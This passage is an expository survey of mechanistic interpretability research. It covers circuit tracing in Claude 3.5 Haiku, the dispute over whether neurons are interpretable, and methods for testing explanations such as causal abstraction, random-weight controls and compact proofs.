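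Lindsey and colleagues found such circuits by drawing attribution graphs, which map how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They didn't draw them from the model's own neurons. They built a substitute model whose parts they hoped would be easier to read, in four steps:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it reads, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a layer of neurons and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer. Theirs had 30 million features, each of which read from one layer and could contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
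2. They ran the real model on one prompt. They then put the transcoder in place of the neurons, copied the attention patterns from the real run, and added a correction wherever the substitute's values were off. With the corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.
3. They calculated the contributions. Because the attention is fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of what came before. If one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the next, it contributes 2.
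4. They removed the features and connections that mattered least, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing activations in the real model.

The corrections contain everything the transcoder missed, and nobody can interpret them. If they are large, the graph may leave out an important part of the computation. The features may also belong to the substitute and not to the model. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that substitutes of this kind bring in outside abstractions, which people can mistake for the model's own. The last step gives some protection, because intervening on a feature the real model doesn't use should have little effect.

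### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, without carrying the one. One path estimates the sum at about 92, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and numbers near 60. The other path handles only the last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

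The last-digit features resemble entries in a memorised table, but the model also uses them where the text contains no explicit sum. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was active in a list of academic references, at a point where the model had to predict the year a journal published its thirty-sixth volume. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They had seen it use a different method internally. The mismatch isn't surprising, because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do sums by whatever method lowered the loss. Asking a chatbot how it works is therefore a poor substitute for examining its internal workings.

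The model adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. Anthropic's engineers could not have learned this from the model's design, even though the algorithm is short enough to state in a sentence.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected to find that it wrote most of the line without a plan and chose a rhyme at the end. This was plausible because the model writes one token at a time, and its basic training objective also scores one token at a time.

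Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated features for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which made sense but didn't rhyme. The planned word also affected the words before it, because the model had to write a line that could end with it.

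These experiments are persuasive because the researchers changed only the planned word and the whole line changed to suit it. They reveal less about why those words were candidates. A graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another.

### How often the method worked

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers add that even these capture only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

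*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a companion paper by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, reports a different figure of about one half. This is how often a substitute for a smaller research model, running without corrections, chose the same next token as the original. The figure measures the substitute's agreement with the model rather than anyone's understanding of it, because the two could agree on a token even if the graph for that token was unreadable.

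Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried a way of reading activations that doesn't depend on labelling millions of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* describes an autoencoder that uses ordinary language in place of the usual list of numbers. One part turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information. Researchers can train the system without examples labelled by people.

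This makes the results far easier to read than a list of features. However, a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true, since the second part might rely on a few key words and ignore the rest. A description of one activation also doesn't show how the model computed it, so it explains less than a circuit does.

### The case for reading neurons directly

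Autoencoders and transcoders are worth using only if the neurons themselves are hard to interpret. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether they are, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's activity as sparse autoencoders did, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. This avoids the errors introduced by substituting an autoencoder or transcoder for part of the model.

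The argument reached a much wider audience in October, when Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition, and he now argues that he and his colleagues misread it.

The neuron that responded to both cats and cars was part of that evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata contends that the neuron responded to a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. On this reading, the neuron had always detected one shape, while the researchers were looking for a category of object.

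The second piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Researchers took this to mean that the network stored the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron uses that combination. He doesn't know of another published circuit of the right kind.

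He also offers a different explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's later layers. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis predicts that smaller networks will pack unrelated things together, but his smaller networks had broader categories instead, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car.

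These are strong results about one image network. For language models, Cammarata relies on surveys of neurons. Earlier surveys were discouraging. A 2023 study by Anthropic scored neurons in a tiny language model from 0 to 14 by how well a person could explain them, and the median score was 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

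Cammarata's new survey covers Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in models like this can take large positive or large negative values, and he counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

He thinks much of what still looks polysemantic comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

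Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the survey includes. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 100 words about the *Titanic* and weakly on 900 words about other ships, steam engines and assorted subjects. Researchers who looked only at the strongest activations would find one job, while researchers who gave every activation equal weight might find none. The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects changes in how researchers count as well as better tools and models.

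### Measuring how much the neurons matter

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published Goodfire's technical evidence on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The neurons in each layer of such a model are divided into groups called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few experts for each token.

Their first test measured how much weak activations matter. For each token, in each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9%. Someone explaining one prediction can therefore ignore most of the neurons and still account for most of the model's performance. The result doesn't show that the model could do without those neurons altogether, because the strongest 320 vary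 from token to token.

As Bushnaq warned, whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the scale. By the scaling formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, that rise is equivalent to a model having about 31% fewer weights. The formula comes from much older models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the weak activations matter.

Tigges and colleagues next asked what the strong activations are for. They traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

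They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** Given a description, another model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation.** The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that they could have hoped to repair.
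- **Writing.** The agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easier than it sounds, because it used random text for comparison. A model given the description "responds to Colorado" only has to reject passages about unrelated subjects. The simulation test is harder, because a vague description wouldn't be enough to predict how strongly a neuron fires on each word.

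### Three objections to studying neurons

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons.

A neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description based only on the neuron's inputs had not mentioned "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

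A neuron that adds "John" in texts about two different people of that name has one role in Cummins's sense, because it contributes the same thing in both cases. Researchers can disagree about whether such a neuron is polysemantic partly because some group its inputs by subject and find two meanings, while others look at what it contributes and find one.

The second reason is that the same concept seems to take a different form in different layers, so a neuron's output in one layer would not show what similar outputs mean in other layers. But Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

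The third reason is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They agree with this objection but think it is less damaging than it sounds. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still interpret them, though there would be more of them to examine.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with tools that need extra training. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Judging by the neurons, most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, seemed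 only to hide it.

### A smaller share of a larger number

All of Goodfire's figures on weak activations came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) tested whether they hold more widely, using 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, it fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token.

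In all four families of ordinary models, which have no experts or router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose, because the models grew much faster than the share fell:

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
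| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the share to anyone reading the explanation. If every neuron had a perfect one-line label, reading the labels for a single token in the largest Gemma model at one per second would take more than three days. An explanation of one particular answer could be much shorter, since many of those neurons may deal with grammar or other matters that don't affect it. But Lillicrap and Kording's worry about length remains even if every neuron can be understood.

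The study also raises doubts about Goodfire's choice of model. Goodfire left out of the test one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. It needs 12% if researchers rank all the active neurons together.

Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly numbers, the neurons in that expert will seem to specialise in numbers, however they would respond to other tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers grouped tokens with a simple automatic method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective as before. They have not yet run this check on the model Goodfire used, and they say its router depends much less on what the token is, so the result may differ.

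This doesn't refute Cammarata's claim about meaning, because a model might need 286,000 neurons for a token and each could still have one clear job. The study shows that a model can be sparse without being simple, and that sparsity in one model is weak evidence about models in general.

### What the critics dispute

Some researchers were unimpressed by the October essay. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first criticism was fair at the time, since Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but the measurements published in November weakened it. The second still applies, because even with a complete set of labels, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

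Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Nanda's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

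*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also gives evidence against neurons as the unit of explanation. In the image network AlexNet, explanations were more complete and easier to understand when they used principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most, instead of individual neurons. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata could reply that it has the same sort of flaws as InceptionV1, but somebody would have to test that.

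Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to their best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work and expects at least some of it to carry over, but points out that those models' architectures aren't public.

The starkest criticism came from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata has acknowledged that some people took the claims too far and that it isn't yet clear how much combinations of neurons matter.

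### Ninety per cent of neurons and 0.01% of the workings

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% differ by a factor of at least 9,000, but they don't directly contradict each other. Cammarata counts the neuron poles whose strong activations have one main theme, giving each pole equal weight regardless of its importance. Hilton estimates how much people understand of everything the model does. The report of Hilton's estimate includes no method, so it is best treated as an expert's judgement that the fraction is tiny.

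Knowing what each neuron in a layer responds to doesn't always reveal what the network computes. In an "exclusive or" network made of three logistic units, the first unit fires when at least one input is on, and the second fires when both are. Someone surveying that layer would count 100% of its neurons as legible. But with different weights on the third unit, the same two neurons could be part of a network that computes "at least one", "both", or "neither or both", and someone who had only the labels wouldn't know which. Checking the connections takes a minute with two neurons, but a language model has billions of connections.

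A good label such as "responds to Colorado" is still too imprecise to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a given word or how much that will affect the answer. Goodfire's simulations recovered 73% of the repairable damage when they replaced single neurons, and only for strong activations. Replacing every neuron with its description at once would be a far harder test, because small errors in one layer would feed into the next.

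Researchers could be right about nine neurons in ten and still have almost no complete explanations of a model's behaviour. If explaining some behaviour requires 88 separate claims about neurons to be right, and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^88, or about 0.01%. Hilton didn't derive the estimate this way, and an explanation with a few mistakes can still be useful.

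Anthropic's success rate falls between the two figures but measures something different from either. Lindsey and colleagues learned something satisfying from a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they counted a prompt as a success if they learned one interesting thing from it. The 36 + 59 circuit is part of a learned algorithm and is supported by causal evidence, but it explains a very small part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku can do.

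inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure with its own neuron labels. The 0.01% figure would be harder to test, because researchers would first have to agree whether to count neurons, connections or capabilities, or to measure the share of the loss that an explanation can recover.

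## How to tell whether an explanation of a network is correct

Before researchers can say how much of a network they understand, they need a way to tell correct explanations from wrong ones that sound just as plausible. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers five principles for doing this, each of which guards against a particular mistake. The principles are based on experiments with brains as well as networks.

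### Five mistakes

Researchers may assume that the parts their method happens to reveal are the right ones to use in an explanation. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond selectively to one aspect of a task. Researchers who left these neurons out of their analysis could still read the same information from the joint activity of the others. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice between neurons, features and circuits as a hypothesis to test.

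A system can also contain information it doesn't use, and researchers can easily mistake this for information it does use. When people look at pictures, researchers can decode the category of the object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. To test whether a system uses the information, researchers can change it and see whether later steps change too.

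Even if changing a part affects behaviour, researchers may not know what the part does. Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistors" illustrate this problem in a chip. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but birds recovered their song after the region was permanently destroyed. Sudden silencing also disrupts other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one, so the effect can't be attributed to that region alone. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. When researchers ablate attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) in language models, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

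A list of what each part does may leave out how the parts depend on each other. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain signal what it is about to do. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't return before the wait was over. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers couldn't have learned by recording each side separately.

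The last mistake is to treat a detail of one network, or of one analysis, as the general mechanism. For example, if researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model, individual features can differ between autoencoders, while the larger sets of directions that the features span stay much the same. A claim about a larger set is then safer than a claim about one feature, and researchers may have to reconsider which parts to explain.

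### Swapping one sum into another

Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a part of a network performs and to predict what will happen when they interfere with that part. Causal abstraction makes this precise. Under its definition, a high-level algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching internal state of the network.

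Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network N that adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. Someone might guess that it adds x and y first, stores the result at a location L, and then adds z. The matching algorithm A has a variable S = x + y. The guess is right about L if, for every pair of inputs a and a′,

A[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

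The left side is the algorithm's output on a when S is set to the value it would have for a′. The right side is the network's output on a when the activations at L are replaced with those from its run on a′. Computing the right side is activation patching, and the left side is an exact prediction of the result.

For the input a = (1, 2, 3), the algorithm normally outputs 6. With S taken from a′ = (4, 5, 6) instead, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 after the swap.

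A single match proves little, though. If L held y + z, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12, and if it held x + z, it would be 2 + 10. The three guesses agree because every number in the second input is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. Using (4, 6, 9) as the second input separates them:

| What L holds | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 10 + 3 = 13 |
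| x + z | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| y + z | 15 + 1 = 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 |

There are a million ordered pairs of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample and report the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

This test can show that an explanation is wrong even when the network's answers all match it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The algorithm proposed to explain it has two internal variables, with 16 possible swaps for each. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on six of the 32 swaps, a score of 81.25%.

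Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition example on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, after training it to add three numbers (x, y and z) from 1 to 10 without error. Up to the fourth layer they could find the three numbers separately, and by the eleventh they could find only the total. In between, each hypothesis about which partial sum the model computes predicted the results of only some swaps correctly. The hypothesis that it computes x + y did best, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y. The researchers propose that the model is in different states for different inputs, and they describe it by combining several simple algorithms. They found that explanations covering more inputs tend to be less accurate.

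Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition in a more general form:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network (no longer a location) and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after intervention i, ω translates i into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The test therefore depends on which translations researchers allow.

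### Three readings of one unit

The hand-made "exclusive or" network shows how more than one explanation can arise. Its first unit's activation is the number of inputs that are on. Its second unit is active only when both inputs are on, and it then cancels the first unit's count.

Two explanations of the network fit all four ordinary runs. In one, the first unit detects "at least one input is on", with both 1 and 2 counting as "yes", and the network outputs yes when this is true and the second unit is off. In the other, the first unit already detects "exactly one input is on", with only 1 counting as "yes", and the rest of the network passes this answer along.

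We can distinguish the two readings by running the network with both inputs off but setting the first unit's activation to 2, its value from the run with both inputs on. The "exactly one" reading predicts no, because neither run had exactly one input on, while the "at least one" reading predicts yes. The network outputs 2, which counts as yes if we treat any output above 0.5 as yes, so the "exactly one" reading is wrong.

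The original description also passes, and it predicts the output of 2 exactly. So two explanations survive even in a network with nine numbers.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", then tested every part of it as a circuit and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit's activations fitted about 536 ways of reading its units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", for a total of 45,543 readings.

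They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms first and then searching the network for places that might implement each one. This search used swaps, the same method that had ruled out a false reading of the hand-made network, but it still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of units in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four functions.

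These totals partly exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places. Many of the 45,543 may differ only in location. The full network also may not rely on a circuit that works on its own. But neither point explains how two different algorithms could both pass every swap. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have this problem, but say that anyone who thinks so needs to show why it would disappear at a larger scale.

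### Why almost any algorithm can fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Each layer must retain enough information to identify the input and have some state that leads to each possible output. The network also needs enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

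The result holds because an unrestricted mapping can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces a different internal state, the mapping can identify the input from the state and assign the value the algorithm's variable should have. When the experimenter changes that value, the mapping can select a state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The resulting perfect match comes from the mapping, so it is not evidence of how the network works.

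Philosophers had already met a similar problem. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. David Chalmers proposed a stricter requirement, that the causal relations among the system's parts must match those in the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a causal requirement isn't enough either if researchers can redefine the parts however they like.

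The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested models from Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". For each model, they trained a flexible mapping between the model and an algorithm with one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

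Researchers have proposed several restrictions on mappings:

- **Only linear mappings.** These can rotate and combine activations but can't carry out a complicated computation. With a linear mapping, the match on the name task improved during training roughly as the model itself did. However, there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which this rule would miss, and the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model.
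- **A separate block for each variable.** *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a general match doesn't say where in the network each variable is, whereas this rule does. It gives little protection if researchers can first re-code the activations in any way they like, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem allows.
- **Success on new inputs.** When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that it hadn't met in training, it did badly.
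- **Short descriptions.** *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) recommends choosing explanations that can be described briefly. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will settle every case, since it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra unit.

Testing on new inputs seems the most useful of these, because it doesn't require researchers to know in advance how the network stores information. A mapping that has only memorised the answers should fail this test, whatever its form.

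### Controls with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many places that some were bound to look significant by chance, and they hadn't corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on networks has the same weakness. Its authors took BERT, a language model from Google, replaced all its weights with random numbers and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Other researchers have found plausible features, circuits and matching algorithms in random networks.

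A probe can score far above chance even on a random network, because the network scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it. The words in positive and negative reviews still produce different activations, and the probe learns to tell them apart. So a high score may not be evidence of what a network learned.

The obvious control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and to trust only findings that go beyond those from the random network. In one paper's tests with probes, this control removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained version of the network, depending on what they want to rule out. Neuroscientists have no similar control because nobody can make a copy of a brain with random connections.

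The paper calls this control "a low bar", and it wouldn't distinguish between the two algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found in one trained network. It rules out explanations that don't depend on the trained weights, but not all wrong explanations are of that kind.

### Comparing explanations across networks

Sun and Toneva developed a way to tell whether two networks share an explanation without first finding that explanation. They call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To apply this definition, they make variants of each network by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, then test whether internal activity differs more between the two networks than between variants of the same network.

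On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 or more within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. Earlier studies had also found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could explain a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

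But the variants are valid only if the earlier studies were right about which parts are irrelevant. Two models could also score highly even if researchers were wrong about the algorithm they share.

### Prediction and construction

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody used in developing it. Stander and colleagues' coset account, for example, predicted the effect of replacing the ReLU. Building the computation by hand is another strict test, because it exposes any step that the explanation leaves vague. Olah's team built working curve detectors this way. However, a working copy shows only that the algorithm can do the job, so researchers must also check that the copy's internal activity resembles the original's.

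Hand-built networks are also useful for testing methods of explanation, because a method that can't recover the algorithm in such a network shouldn't be trusted on networks whose algorithms are unknown. Sun and Toneva generated their 600 list-checking networks from algorithms they wrote, so they knew the right answer for each one.

Most of these tests use a sample of inputs, so an explanation might still fail on other inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) developed algorithms that find circuits and prove that these circuits agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs.

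### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest measuring understanding of a network by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who knows how it works should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less computation.

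Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a 20 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention as a 10.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The team wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on the explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern:

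| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| How the network attends and copies | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is shorter because any of these networks that gives the right answer for certain simple lists, containing at most three different numbers, must also give the right answer for the more varied lists related to them. The third proof takes even less work because it treats many small numbers alike, since the model gives them little attention. It also relies on some parts of the network barely responding to certain inputs. Without that fact, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

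In this test, a vague or false explanation gives a weak guarantee, because the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues confirmed that among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards explanations that are both accurate and simple.

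Assuming the worst also makes the method hard to scale. Suppose an explanation is off by 0.001 at the first layer, and each of the next 20 layers could at most double the error. A proof would have to allow for an error of about 1,000, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues met this problem in a one-layer network, where approximating several matrices separately made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

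Later work has extended the method without solving this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation of networks that combine rearrangements led to stronger guarantees for proofs of the same length. It also shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. It reports a meaningful guarantee for single layers of neurons in a language model with 33 million weights, but not for the whole model.

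A short proof is therefore good evidence of understanding, but the lack of one is weak evidence against it. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a good explanation of the 151 models, which are right 99.9% of the time. Yet the third proof guarantees only 70% accuracy, and some proofs that use more of the explanation guarantee only about 30%.

### Whether there should be only one explanation

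We should expect a network to have more than one correct functional explanation, because each capacity needs its own analysis and an analysis can be more or less detailed. In the "exclusive or" network, the explanation "at least one but not both" follows from the counting explanation if we ignore the difference between 1 and 2. These explanations don't conflict, and which is better depends on whether we want to predict the exact output or only a yes or no.

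Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude this harmless kind of variety by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation. Some of the remaining variety may come from redundancy. If a network has two paths that can each produce the answer alone, a researcher who finds only one has a real but incomplete explanation. The complete explanation includes both paths and how they interact, as it does for the two sides of the mouse's brain.

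Two explanations might also describe different things and still predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities to make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and nobody takes the existence of both as evidence that physicists don't understand how a pendulum swings.

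It is a defect, however, if several explanations pass the available tests but predict different results in a new case. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names but failed on new ones, so a perfect score gave no reason to trust them elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions when several paths are each enough to produce a behaviour, and tighter limits on acceptable explanations when the data fit too many. Researchers who study networks are well placed to do both, because they can usually run an experiment that would distinguish two explanations once they have found one.

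## Whether knowing how a model works shows that it does not understand

Even if every step in a correct explanation of how a language model answers questions were arithmetic, it wouldn't follow that the model understands nothing. Some people think they already know enough about how the model works to conclude this, because it "only multiplies matrices" or "only predicts the next word". The conclusion may be true, but neither description is enough to establish it.

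### What "only" leaves out

The same argument would show that people understand nothing. Neurons signal by letting charged atoms, called ions, through channels in their membranes. At that level a brain only moves ions around, yet people understand things, so the form of the argument must be flawed. The comparison shows only that a true description of small steps doesn't rule out a true description of what they do together, not that language models resemble brains.

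Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Someone commits it by arguing that a system can't have a mental capacity simply because its operations can be described in less flattering terms. Their example is a piano, which can produce harmony although it is a collection of hammers striking strings. To make the argument valid, a critic has to add the premise that a system which performs only the operations described can't have the capacity, however its parts are organised.

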